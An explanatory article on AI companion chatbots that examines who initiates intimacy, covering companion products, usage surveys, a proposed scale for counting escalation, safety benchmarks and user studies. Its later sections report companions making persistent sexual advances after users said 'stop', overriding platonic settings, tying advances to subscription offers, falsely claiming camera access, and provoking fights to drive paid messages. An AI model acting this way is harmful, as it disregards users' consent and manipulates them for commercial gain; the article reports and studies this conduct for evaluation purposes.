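# Who should initiate intimacy when a language model acts as a companion

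## What a companion model is

A companion model is a large language model that someone uses for an ongoing friendship or romance. A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue writing, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT uses one to write one side of a conversation. The same program can draft a letter for one person and play the role of another person's boyfriend. It becomes a companion when someone keeps returning to the same character for company, often for months, with no task to finish.

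People were confiding in computers long before language models existed. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script turned a user's sentences back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Users told it private things, which alarmed Weizenbaum. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, an "empathetic" social chatbot, in China in 2014. Replika followed in 2017, after its founder had trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. Rijo (2026) recounts this history in *Explaining companion chatbot* and argues that companions differ commercially from ordinary software because companies design them so that conversations never quite end, whereas an assistant's session ends once the user has an answer.

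### The kinds of companion product

Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid are dedicated companion apps, which people install to have someone to talk to. Each Replika user shapes their own character, while Character.AI users write characters and publish them for others. By May 2026, Character.AI had more than eighteen million characters and over twenty million monthly users, according to Rijo. Novi, a less famous service, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating Novi in January 2026 over its age checks.

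These businesses can fail while the relationships are still going on. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app, its brand and its models with a bid of over $32 million, and that the app would keep running. The sale still needs court approval. The hearing is on 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

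Some companion characters are part of larger products. The best-known is Ani, an animated character that xAI added to its assistant Grok in 2025. xAI wrote the character, whereas users on Replika and Character.AI write much of theirs. Someone may also have opened Grok for a reason other than companionship.

Other people take a general assistant as a partner, although nobody offered it to them as one. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied a Reddit forum where over 75,000 members discuss their romantic AI companions, most of them on ChatGPT. The researchers analysed some 41,900 posts and comments, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Such small, self-selected groups can show how these relationships work but not how common anything is, and the researchers do not present the survey as representative. Members write instructions that fix how their companion should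 behave, and some move a companion to another company's assistant when an update spoils it. Lee and colleagues use the term companion "initiative" for the proactive steps a companion takes to deepen the relationship, and they found that people form their idea of who the companion is partly from the steps they see it take.

General assistants probably provide most AI companionship. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, surveyed over 2,000 adults and found that those who turned to AI for emotional support or social contact mainly used chatbots like ChatGPT (Vallance, 2025, *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*, BBC News). A UK trial suggests the same. In June 2026 the engineering body IEEE published a recommended practice on emulated empathy that covers personal assistants and "co-pilots" as well as products sold as companions, as the chair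 of its working group explains in *Intimate functionality* (Tech Policy Press). A rule about intimacy that applied only to dedicated companion apps would therefore miss much of the behavior it was meant to govern.

### From a message to a reply

In any companion product, several parts shape what the companion says, and different people control them. Rijo describes a language model wrapped in a persona, a memory store and a set of human-like cues. The persona is the character the model plays. The user, another user or the company that runs the product (the operator) may have written it. The operator also adds standing instructions and filters.

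In an invented example, a man opens a companion app and picks Mara, a character written by another user. In her persona description, a paragraph he may never see, she bakes bread on the night shift, teases people, and has been secretly in love with him for a year. The author also wrote an opening message, which appears before the man types anything. In it, Mara pushes a warm roll across the counter and tells him she saved it for him. He replies that he has had a terrible day at work.

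His message first goes through a content filter, typically a smaller program that scores text for material the operator forbids. A complaint about work gets through. The app then puts together one long text for the model. It starts with the operator's instructions, which might be to stay in character, keep replies short and end on a question. Mara's description follows, then a few lines from stored memory (he is divorced, he likes rain), then the recent conversation, beginning with the roll on the counter, and finally his new sentence. The model retains nothing from one message to the next, so a fact about the man cannot affect the reply if the app leaves it out of this text.

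The model now calculates how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier pieces and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The likelihoods depend on the assembled text and on the model's training. The developer first fitted the model to a vast amount of human writing, including love stories, and then adjusted it towards replies that people or automatic graders had scored highly. When the text describes a woman in love and an unhappy man at her counter late at night, a tender gesture is a very ordinary way for it to continue. In this reply, Mara takes his hand, although he has not said anything romantic.

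The operator may run a second filter over the reply before the man sees it. A filter that looks for explicit or dangerous material won't block a description of holding hands. The app then presents the reply as if it came from a person. Rijo summarises court documents on Character.AI that list typing indicators, programmed pauses, hesitations such as "um", and a voice with tone and inflection.

The app may then save a summary of the exchange. If the summary records that the two grew closer, the next conversation starts from that point, whether or not the man would have put it that way. These records also have market value. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the firm that won Character.AI's auction had sought its users' accounts and chat logs, and that state attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts in that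 data.

The next morning, the man gets a message from Mara saying she has been thinking about him. This time the app started the exchange, either on a schedule or after a period of silence, by giving the model the same material with an instruction to get in touch. Unprompted contact is so typical of these products that New York's companion law includes unprompted questions about feelings in its definition of a companion product.

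Operators can reserve longer memory, better models, voice or romantic modes for paying users. When romance is a paid feature, a free-tier character that hints at it is also advertising it. Character.AI has a free basic tier and a subscription that costs $9.99 a month. Rijo cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of users across the whole category subscribe. Rijo puts the revenue of romantic and adult companion apps at $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $82 million for companion apps of every kind a year earlier.

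Mara's story could turn romantic because of the author's description, the operator's instructions, the model's training, a slanted memory or the morning message. A general assistant usually has no opening message or character written as love-struck, and any persona comes mostly from the user's own requests and instructions. But the user still has no control over the model's training. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 set off a backlash in the communities that Lee and colleagues studied. Members of these communities found model updates and new safety restrictions more disruptive to their relationships than the opinions of friends or the public.

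### How many people use companions, and for what

On 24 November 2026 Ofcom published new survey figures and a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on the emergence of AI companions. According to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026), the paper looks beyond individual harmful messages and suggests that the trouble may lie in how an exchange develops over time, with a chatbot that seems attentive, adapts to earlier conversations and offers reassurance. Mara's case follows this pattern. No single message would trigger a filter, but by the second day the man has a girlfriend, or something close to one.

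Ofcom's news release *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) announced that children and adults alike were turning to chatbots for companionship. It is less clear how many adults do so. *Teenagers Now Rely on AI Chatbots to Make Decisions* (2026), a Bengali news report from bdnews24.com, states that of 2,081 adults in Great Britain, 64% had recently used a chatbot, 12% had talked with AI-created characters and 8% had used chatbots for purposes related to mental health. It is not clear whether the 12% is a share of all adults or only of chatbot users; if only of users, it comes to about 8% of adults. Talking with a character also doesn't imply a relationship, since the 12% would include someone who spent one evening questioning an imitation Napoleon.

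The children's half of the same survey shows how much wording can affect a figure. Among users aged 8 to 17, 9% used chatbots for company or to have someone to talk to. Just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had done role-play with a chatbot, which included asking it to act like a person. The difference in age bands is hardly enough to explain such a wide gap. Teenagers who role-play with a chatbot do not necessarily think of it as company.

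Ofcom had reported another 12% figure in the spring, in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), based on a survey of 7,533 UK adults in autumn 2025. Some 54% used AI tools, and 12% of those users did so "for conversational purposes", rising to 19% among people aged 25 to 34. That makes between 6% and 7% of all adults. The match with November's figure is a coincidence, since the spring figure concerned conversation and November's concerned characters. Ofcom presented the spring result under the heading of companionship, and Carrigan (2026), in *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, objected that it was treating conversation and companionship as the same thing. The objection is fair, because a person who chats with an assistant while working alone at home may want only some conversation.

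Surveys that ask broader questions count more people. The AI Security Institute's survey put "emotional support or social interaction" into one category and found that one in three UK adults used AI for it, with one in 25 doing so daily. The Oxford Internet Institute surveyed 2,000 UK adults in December 2025 and asked about these purposes separately. *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reported that 31% of regular users went to language models for personal and emotional support. That category included help with decisions, so the 31% is a better measure of how many people discuss their lives with a model than of how many have a companion. A quarter had "meaningful conversation" with models at least occasionally, and only a small minority used the characters on apps such as Replika and Character.AI.

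The highest figure comes from the research organisation Autonomy, whose *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people in the UK aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. Ofcom's spring survey found that 79% of those aged 16 to 24 used AI tools of any kind. Many of Autonomy's respondents probably counted ordinary assistants as companions, because the two figures are so close.

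In Autonomy's survey, the only one of these to give a figure for intimacy, one in ten of the young people reported "intimate or sexual interactions" with AI companions. The phrase can cover anything from a single experiment to a two-year relationship. The figure also comes from the age group that uses AI most, so it would be a mistake to apply it to adults in general. Read cautiously, the British surveys suggest that well under a tenth of adults regularly talk to a model for the sake of the conversation, and that fewer still do so romantically, though this may not be true of the young. More than a billion people now use AI worldwide, so even a small share is a very large number of people.

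These figures don't show how the intimate conversations began. Some users ask for a romance outright and choose or write a character for it. Others are like the man at the bakery counter, who mentioned a bad day and then had someone take his hand. The question is who may take the first step toward intimacy, the person or the companion model.

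## What counts as initiating intimacy, and how it is measured

Who took the first step, Mara or the man at the bakery counter, depends on what counts as a step. The framing of a conversation is whether it is neutral, friendly, flirtatious, romantic or sexual at a given moment. Framing is separate from topic. A question about contraception has a sexual topic but a neutral framing, and a conversation about bread can be flirtatious.

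Escalation is a move to a more intimate framing than the conversation has had so far. It is user-led if the user introduces the new framing and model-led if the model does, regardless of what caused the model to do so.

### A scale for framing

Counting escalations requires a numeric scale. The five levels below are an illustration, not an established instrument, and nobody has tested how often two readers would assign the same level.

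| Level | Framing | What a message at this level does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neutral | Deals with a task or a fact, with ordinary politeness |
| 1 | Friendly | Shows personal warmth or an interest in the other's life |
| 2 | Flirtatious | Plays with the idea of attraction, in a way either side could laugh off |
| 3 | Romantic | States or takes for granted love, longing or being a couple |
| 4 | Sexual | Expresses sexual desire, or describes sexual activity between the two |

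The user's ceiling is the highest level that the user has introduced or clearly accepted. A model message is a model-led escalation when its level exceeds that ceiling. For example, the model escalates if it flirts when the ceiling is 1, but not if the user was already flirting. A user message is a user-led escalation when its level is higher than any that either side has already reached.

A user clearly accepts a level by replying at the same level or by agreeing to it in words. Changing the subject doesn't count as acceptance, and neither does answering only the practical part of a message. An advance that the user ignores leaves the ceiling where it was and does not make the conversation flirtatious, so a second advance at the same level counts as another model-led escalation. When a user asks the model to stop, the ceiling falls to whatever level the user still wants.

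A single ladder is flawed because it ranks sex above love, and many people want one without the other. Someone who asks for an erotic scene has a ceiling of 4, so a declaration of love, at level 3, would not count as an escalation even if they did not want one at all. A careful study would score romance and sex separately, with a ceiling for each, but one ladder is enough to show how the counting works.

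### A worked exchange

In an invented exchange of eight messages, a woman asks a general assistant to suggest a film for the evening (level 0). The assistant names one, says it is glad she is getting a night off, and asks about her week (1). She answers (1). It replies that whoever gets the other half of her sofa is lucky, and that it is a little jealous (2). She flirts back, asking what it would do with half a sofa (2), and it keeps up the joke (2). She writes that she wishes it were her boyfriend (3). The assistant responds by describing the evening as a sexual encounter between them (4).

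| Message | Writer | Level | User's ceiling beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | 0 | none yet | Starting point |
| 2 | Model | 1 | 0 | Model-led escalation |
| 3 | User | 1 | 0 | User accepts level 1 |
| 4 | Model | 2 | 1 | Model-led escalation |
| 5 | User | 2 | 1 | User accepts level 2 |
| 6 | Model | 2 | 2 | No change |
| 7 | User | 3 | 2 | User-led escalation |
| 8 | Model | 4 | 3 | Model-led escalation |

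The conversation becomes more intimate four times, and the model initiates three of these increases, or 75%. It introduces both personal warmth and flirtation, and the user follows each time. She is the first to mention romance, in the seventh message, but the model's earlier moves had made that a small step. In the eighth message, the model moves from romance to sex without being asked. A researcher who searched only for the first romantic message would wrongly label the exchange user-led and miss the model's move to sex.

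Searching the same transcript for the first sexual message would produce the opposite label. Any method that uses a single threshold has this problem, because the label depends on which threshold it uses.

The 75% figure has weaknesses too. It gives asking about someone's week, which is ordinary small talk, the same weight as starting a sexual scene. Without the rise to friendliness, the model's share is two out of three, and if only the rises to romance and sex count, it is one out of two. A model that jumped from 0 to 4 in one message would count as escalating only once, so a study should record the size of each rise as well as the number. The order of messages also doesn't prove that one caused the next, because the woman may have opened the app hoping for a boyfriend and waited for a cue.

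### Hard cases

Compliments are hard to classify. If a user writes "you're wonderful" after the model has repaired a spreadsheet, the message could be thanks or a first move toward intimacy. Only a clear move raises the ceiling, so the message counts as friendly, and replying with a declaration of love would be a model-led escalation of two levels. If the user did mean more than thanks, the model loses little by staying friendly, because the user can say so in the next message.

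A hint from the model is harder to code because its ambiguity can shift responsibility to the user. For example, the model might write that it knows a good way to make her forget her week, which she can take as another film recommendation or as an advance. If she answers flirtatiously, she is the first to flirt openly in the transcript, though she may only have been responding to the model's hint. If the fourth message in the worked exchange had been a hint of this kind, a coder who read it as friendly would credit the rise to level 2 to the user, and the model's share of the rises would drop from three out of four (75%) to two out of four (50%).

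One way to score ambiguous messages is to give the model's message the highest level of intimacy an ordinary reader would find in it, and the user's the lowest. This follows from the requirement that the user's acceptance be clear, but it will overstate how often the model leads. A study could repeat the count with the rule reversed and publish both figures. If they are far apart, most of the escalation in the data happens through hints.

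Some users accept a romantic framing before the first message by choosing a persona plainly labelled "girlfriend". Because the user made that choice, it is reasonable to set the ceiling at 3 from the start, so a flirtatious greeting is not an escalation. A sexual greeting would be, since many people want a girlfriend character for affection. This reasoning applies only if the label was visible and the user made the choice. The man who met Mara may have known only that she was a baker, in which case his ceiling was 0 when she pushed the roll across the counter. If an operator switches every new account to a romantic mode, a researcher can't infer anything about the user from the setting.

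A user who asks to be surprised lets the model choose what happens next but doesn't specify a level of intimacy. In a friendly conversation, a strange story or an unexpected question satisfies the request, while a confession of love goes beyond anything the user has introduced. "Surprise me, and flirt a little" allows intimacy up to level 2. With "I'd like you to make the first move", the user has also brought up romance and asked the model to go first. A rule based on prior permission would need to distinguish these two requests from a simple request to be surprised.

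The definition works poorly when a user comes back after a long time. Suppose a user and a companion model were exchanging endearments in March, and in September the user returns to ask for a recipe. Read literally, the definition keeps the ceiling at 3, so a reply that begins "I've missed you, my love" doesn't count as escalation. But framing depends on the current conversation, which is about a recipe. Starting every conversation at 0 would fix this, but someone who said goodnight to a partner yesterday doesn't expect to be treated as a stranger in the morning. A study therefore needs a cut-off after which the old ceiling lapses. The choice between a week and a month is arbitrary, so researchers should state which they used. The model may be unable to apply any cut-off if the app's memory records that the two are a couple but not when they last spoke.

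### The model, the operator and the author of the persona

The definition deliberately ignores causes, so counting initiations leaves open whose initiative each one was. The division of labour is unusually easy to see on Character.AI. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a character's creator there must supply a name and a greeting, while a tagline, a description and a longer definition are optional. A conversation then usually opens with the greeting. The operator has arranged for the character to speak first, the character's creator decides what it says, and the model writes its later messages.

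Between April and August 2025, the researchers, most of them at New York University, collected the texts of 5,761,412 characters by 337,863 creators, the largest such collection up to then. They analysed more closely the 1,468 most popular characters, by messages exchanged or by upvotes, and a random sample of 1,000 written in English. They found that the texts of 63% of the popular characters and 51% of the random ones set up an intimate relationship with the user.

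The "intimate" category was broad. It included husbands and girlfriends, but also secret crushes and characters whose listed traits, such as "flirty", made romance likely. It would start at level 2 of the five-level scale. The researchers still think they may have undercounted intimate characters, because they labeled 32% of the popular characters and 43% of the random ones "general" and suspect that some of the creators had romance in mind. Only about one character in twenty was clearly set up for something else, such as family life.

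A typical popular character is therefore disposed towards romance before the user types anything. One whose text includes the line "would you be mine? would u be my baby tonight?" had over 24 million message exchanges. Many users will have known they were choosing a romantic character, as when they opened a chat with "Mafia Boss Fling", which had more than 133 million exchanges. For characters like these, both the author's initiative and the user's choice favour romance, as with the persona labelled "girlfriend".

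The study covers what creators wrote, and as the researchers point out, a description shows how its creator wanted a character to behave, not how it behaved. The coders also considered all the text, so the 63% is not the share of characters that flirt in their opening message. Someone could calculate that share from the same data. A greeting comes before the user's first word, so the proportion of greetings at level 2 or above would directly measure how often creators write characters to make the first move. The sample also may not represent adults. Character.AI still admitted teenagers when the researchers collected the data, and the researchers took the many school settings as a sign of a young user base.

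The researchers also read 2,078 Reddit posts to find out how users responded to these characters. Some users complained of unwanted sexual or romantic turns, including one whose character proposed marriage after a single compliment. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. One user wrote that a favourite character, once bold, now "never takes any initiative". The operator had tightened its filters over the years, and users blamed them for making characters duller. An operator can evidently reduce a character's initiative as well as increase it.

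Users disagreed about who was responsible when a character behaved badly. Some blamed authors who didn't know how to write a character, some blamed the company, and others asked what the complaining user had done to provoke it. Some authors warned in the greeting that they could not fully control what came next. NYU Tandon's own summary, *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, concludes that no single party fully controls the outcome. That description is fair, but the inquiry should not end there, because each party does control its own part.

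An experimenter could separate the effects of the persona, the model's training and the operator's instructions by changing one at a time. If a model flirts while playing Mara but stops when given a blank persona, the author's text made the difference. If Mara flirts on one company's model but not on another's, the training did. Running the same conversation with and without the operator's instructions would isolate their effect. These effects may depend on each other, since a love-struck description may affect only a model that already leans towards romance. Even so, the results would show who could fix the problem. An operator can rewrite its own instructions in an afternoon, but revising millions of personas written by other people would be much harder.

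### What existing tests measure

None of the main published tests of companion behaviour records whether the user or the model escalated intimacy first. They measure related things, and researchers have released data from two of them that others could rescore.

The earliest measure is *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark, or fixed set of test prompts, from the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers selected 53 detailed personal accounts from 698 Reddit posts about ChatGPT that contained the word "companion". From these they listed users' companionship behaviours, such as giving the model a name, confiding in it or calling it a romantic partner. Three language models then each wrote four prompts for each of 31 behaviours, and the researchers removed four poor ones, leaving 368.

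Each prompt is a single user message, and the model replies once. The scoring sorts behaviours in the reply into three categories. Companionship-reinforcing behaviour includes flattery, claims to have human feelings, attempts to prolong the conversation and suggestions that the model is better than human company. Boundary-maintaining behaviour includes pointing the user towards other people and resisting being treated as a person. Anything else is neutral. The four models tested, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, all reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, although they differed markedly from one another. These models were from mid-2025, so the results are dated.

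A reply can reinforce companionship without escalating intimacy. In one prompt, a user thanks the model and says it seems to be the only one who truly understands. Gemma-3 replied that this meant a great deal and brightened its day, but added that it was an AI. Kaffee and colleagues highlight parts of this reply as encouraging companionship. The prompt and the reply are both friendly on the five-level scale, so the model did not escalate. Claiming feelings may well deepen an attachment without changing the framing.

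Rescoring single replies could reveal a sudden escalation, such as a declaration of love in answer to thanks, but not a gradual one like that in the film exchange, where each step was small and depended on the user's answer to the last. The prompts about romantic partners also start at a high level of intimacy, so only a sexual reply would count as an escalation.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika in longer conversations with simulated users, each played by another language model. The nine characters represented people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and a member of the "incel" community of men who resent their lack of sexual partners. A clinical psychologist reviewed the character descriptions. Another program checked each simulated user's message before it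 was sent and returned it for rewriting if it strayed from the character or the topic.

Each simulated user first got to know Replika by chatting about family, work and hobbies. The researchers then gave it a sensitive scenario, in conversations of up to 15 turns. Some of the 25 scenarios were specific to one condition, and others, including infidelity and sexual roleplay, were common to all. The researchers collected 1,674 pairs of messages and judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food they had eaten. An emotion classifier labelled 39.8% of Replika's replies curious, 20.7% caring and almost none disapproving.

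These results concern whether Replika went along with dangerous statements. They are little evidence of who initiates intimacy, because the simulated users had instructions to pursue the scenario, so conversations became sexual because of the script. The researchers had also set every account to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. If that setting counts as the user's choice, the ceiling is 3 before the first message. The emotion labels would not help either, because a "caring" message could be friendly, romantic or something in between.

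The introductory chats are more promising because the simulated user was instructed to talk about ordinary life, so any sexual remark from Replika would almost certainly have been unprompted. Juneja and Lomidze have published their data, and scoring these chats for framing would be a fairly small job. Repeating the chats with accounts set to friendship would be better still, because any flirtation would exceed the ceiling.

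### Scores from OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, when it releases a model. It introduced a test of emotional reliance in 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines the test as checking that the model does not produce content that OpenAI's policies forbid on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) added separate scores for users under 18. The company built the tests from difficult real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. A score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules, so 0.971 means that about 29 in every thousand did. OpenAI warns that these rates do not measure how often such failures happen in normal use.

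| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, users under 18 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Emotional reliance, users under 18 | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Sexual content, general test | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated long conversations | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |

For the under-18 tests, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions, so the small drop in emotional reliance may be noise. The fall in Sol's general score for sexual content was significant. OpenAI runs the general test on the model without its surrounding safeguards, and it reported adding a separate layer to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. A model and the product built on it can therefore behave differently even when one company makes both, and a tester who examined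 only the finished product might have missed the change in the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra, the next major model, outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including sexual content and emotional reliance. The largest gains were in two other categories, eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. The August figures for Sol give a rough baseline, but OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across cards because its tests and graders change. OpenAI's October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), still include a section on under-18 users.

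Outside testers have confirmed part of this. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests of more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a teen mode in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay in these tests. The institute still rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk", partly because parents' accounts received no alert when testers posing as teenagers discussed suicide.

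OpenAI trains the model not to take part in romantic roleplay with anyone known or predicted to be under 18. A romantic reply to a teenager is therefore a failure whether the model or the teenager began it, and a test doesn't need to record who went first. With adults, who went first may decide whether a reply was acceptable, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't show it. A model that writes a love scene because an adult asked for one could produce the same final message, and receive the same score, as a model that volunteers one to an adult who wanted a film recommendation.

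OpenAI's simulated long conversations come closest to a test of initiative. A program plays the user and reacts to what the model writes, and the grader judges every message from the model, not only the last. But the grader checks each message against OpenAI's policy, and the simulated users try to draw out bad responses. To measure initiative, the grader would also have to assign a level to both sides' messages and keep track of the user's ceiling.

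The simulated users would also have to change. One kind would stay friendly throughout, neither flirting nor objecting, so any flirtatious, romantic or sexual message would be model-led. A second would match each escalation by the model but never escalate unprompted, which would show how far the model goes without resistance. A third would flirt once and then change the subject, to test whether the model also drops the flirtation. Running all three with a blank persona and then with a random sample of the Character.AI descriptions would begin to separate what the model initiates from what the persona descriptions prompt. Real people would still need to check the scoring, because a simulated user has no view of its own on whether an ambiguous compliment was an advance.

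## When the model moves first: users' reports and likely causes

None of the main published tests records who escalated first, so the evidence on model-led escalation comes mostly from users' later accounts. Some users felt harassed by an app they had installed for friendship. Others were delighted when a companion expressed romantic feelings, and many say that neither side planned the escalation.

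### Complaints about Replika

The largest set of complaints concerns Replika. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews posted on the American Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped 51,730 that were either too short to interpret or long enough to make the analysis expensive, then used a sentiment classifier to select the negative ones, which left 35,105.

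To find the relevant reviews, the researchers defined online sexual harassment as any unwelcome sexual behaviour on a digital platform that leaves a person offended, humiliated or intimidated. Two people separately applied this definition to the same 500 reviews and almost never disagreed. Their kappa was 0.994, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers then gave those 500 reviews to two OpenAI models. GPT-4 matched the human readers slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.837 against 0.799), but the cheaper model was good enough, so they used it to sort the full set. It flagged 1,040 reviews. Human readers checked all of these, rejected 240 as false alarms and kept 800.

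The researchers then read the 800 reviews and built a list of 13 codes for what had happened and how the user had reacted. Two researchers tested the list on successive samples until they agreed well (kappas between 0.64 and 1.0), and one coded the rest. Seven of the codes describe what happened, and a review could receive more than one, so their shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
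|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual behaviour, with too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |
| Advances that persisted | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, sent or requested | 106 | 13.2% |
| A romantic or sexual approach that led to a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| A safety control that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual talk very early on | 79 | 9.9% |
| Uncomfortable role-play | 23 | 2.9% |

Reviewers who complained of persistence described a chatbot that carried on after "no" and "stop", and in one case after the user had mentioned being in a relationship. The 85 reviews about failed controls describe similar behavior. Replika users could vote a reply down, tell the chatbot to stop, or choose a type of relationship such as friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner, and reviewers reported that each of these had failed. One user had picked the brother setting to prevent flirting, but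 the chatbot flirted anyway. That setting put the user's ceiling at 1 on the five-level scale before the first message, so this is about as clear a case of model-led escalation as a short review can provide. Another user had paid for the romantic partner setting and complained that the chatbot was sexually aggressive. This also counts as model-led escalation, because a romantic label puts the ceiling at 3.

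In reviews about subscriptions, users said the chatbot started a romantic or sexual exchange, often followed by a blurred picture recognisable as a nude or something close to it, and the app then offered a premium account. One reviewer got the offer at the seventh message, along with the explanation that the AI had missed them. By these accounts, non-paying users could bring up sex less easily than the app could. A keyword filter marked sexual subjects as premium content, and one user with a somewhat sexual problem complained of being unable even to mention it.

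The most common reaction that Namvarpour and colleagues coded, in 111 reviews, was worry about privacy or about children using the app. Some of the privacy fears came from the chatbot's claims to be watching through the phone's camera, which the researchers attributed to the model making things up. Thirty-nine reviewers said they had wanted a platonic companion, 24 said the shift to sexual content had got in the way of emotional support, and 20 missed an earlier, less sexual version of Replika. Twenty-one identified themselves as minors, and any sexual exchange with them was a failure regardless of who began it.

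The 800 reviews are 2.3% of the negative ones and about 0.5% of all those collected, but neither figure estimates how often Replika made unwanted advances. Both are shares of reviews, whereas Replika had more than ten million registered users by October 2024, and most people who install an app never review it. A review also doesn't show whether the chatbot made one unwanted remark or made them for a month. People with a grievance are more likely to write reviews, which inflates the share. But people who uninstalled the app without reviewing it are missing, and the sentiment filter removed otherwise positive reviews that mentioned unwanted flirting. The human readers checked only the 1,040 reviews that the model flagged, so there may be more complaints among the 34,065 it did not flag.

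The researchers also looked for unwelcome sexual behaviour rather than sexual behaviour that the model introduced, so the complaints are an imperfect measure of who initiated. A reviewer may have flirted first and left that out, and a user who enjoyed the chatbot's first move had no reason to complain. The 800 complaints still show that unwanted advances reached a large number of people over several years and that the controls meant to prevent them sometimes failed.

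### Inside longer relationships

Short reviews give little detail about how an advance came about. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, collected more by interviewing 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Each interview lasted about an hour. Thirteen participants then shared excerpts from their chat histories in response to prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. The companions ran on dedicated apps, including Replika, Kindroid and Character.AI, and on general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

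One woman, who used Claude and Gemini, was discussing a topic with her companion when it wrote an essay on the subject and ended by thanking "my human partner". She asked what it had just written. It answered by asking whether she would be willing, and she said yes. "Partner" is ambiguous, since people also have partners in research and business, and their relationship would not have changed if the companion had explained that it meant a collaborator. Its question turned the hint into a proposal. Someone coding the transcript using the least romantic reasonable reading of each user message would find no romantic move from her until after the companion had made its own.

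A man who used ChatGPT said his companion had sometimes flirted unprompted before they were a couple. In a story he had set up, the two slept in separate rooms. The companion ran over, said it wanted to sleep beside him and got into his bed, then narrated that his character stayed asleep until morning. He doesn't appear to have minded, and the relationship was still going on when he spoke to the researchers. But the companion had written his part as well as its own, and by keeping his character asleep, it removed the point in the story at which he might have answered.

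Two women did object, but it had no effect. One, on the Chinese app Maoxiang, said her companion turned every topic sexual and went into sexual fantasies before answering a simple question. When she complained, it replied that their relationship had already reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. The other, on Character.AI, was typing about making dinner when her companion began commenting on her body. She told it to stop, and it apologised but then started again.

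Users can easily misread a companion's apology, because a person's apology is usually some indication of what they will do next. The model apologises because an apology is a likely continuation after a rebuke. Unless the app stores the objection where it will influence later replies, the model generates its next reply from the same persona and nearly the same history as before.

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. The term fits some of their cases better than others. One participant's companion would pick fights and block her. She used up her free messages trying to win it back and then had to pay for more, which clearly benefited the product. The benefit is less clear in the essay, which came from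 a general assistant with no romantic mode to sell, although any company gains something from a user who keeps coming back. The researchers observed what companions wrote and how people felt about it but did not see the companies' instructions or training, so their statement that these systems are "designed to hold onto their users" is an inference from behaviour. The study had 16 participants, some recruited because they had posted about their relationships, so it cannot show how common any of this is.

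### Users who welcomed it, and users who planned nothing

A companion that never takes the lead disappoints a fair number of users. The woman with the essay welcomed her companion's question and was still with it one to two years into the relationship. Another participant had gone to Kindroid because it would make explicit images, which other apps refused to do. The study of Character.AI's personas found far more complaints about too little sexual content than about unwanted advances.

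The best source on satisfied users is *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of the Reddit forum of that name. It covers the 1,506 top-ranked posts between December 2024 and August 2025, when the forum had just over 27,000 members. One member announced that her companion, Kasper, had "decided to propose" after five months. By her account, Kasper described a kind of ring, she sent photos of some she had found online, and Kasper chose one. She was overjoyed, and it would be odd to class her with the reviewers who felt harassed, even though she says the companion proposed.

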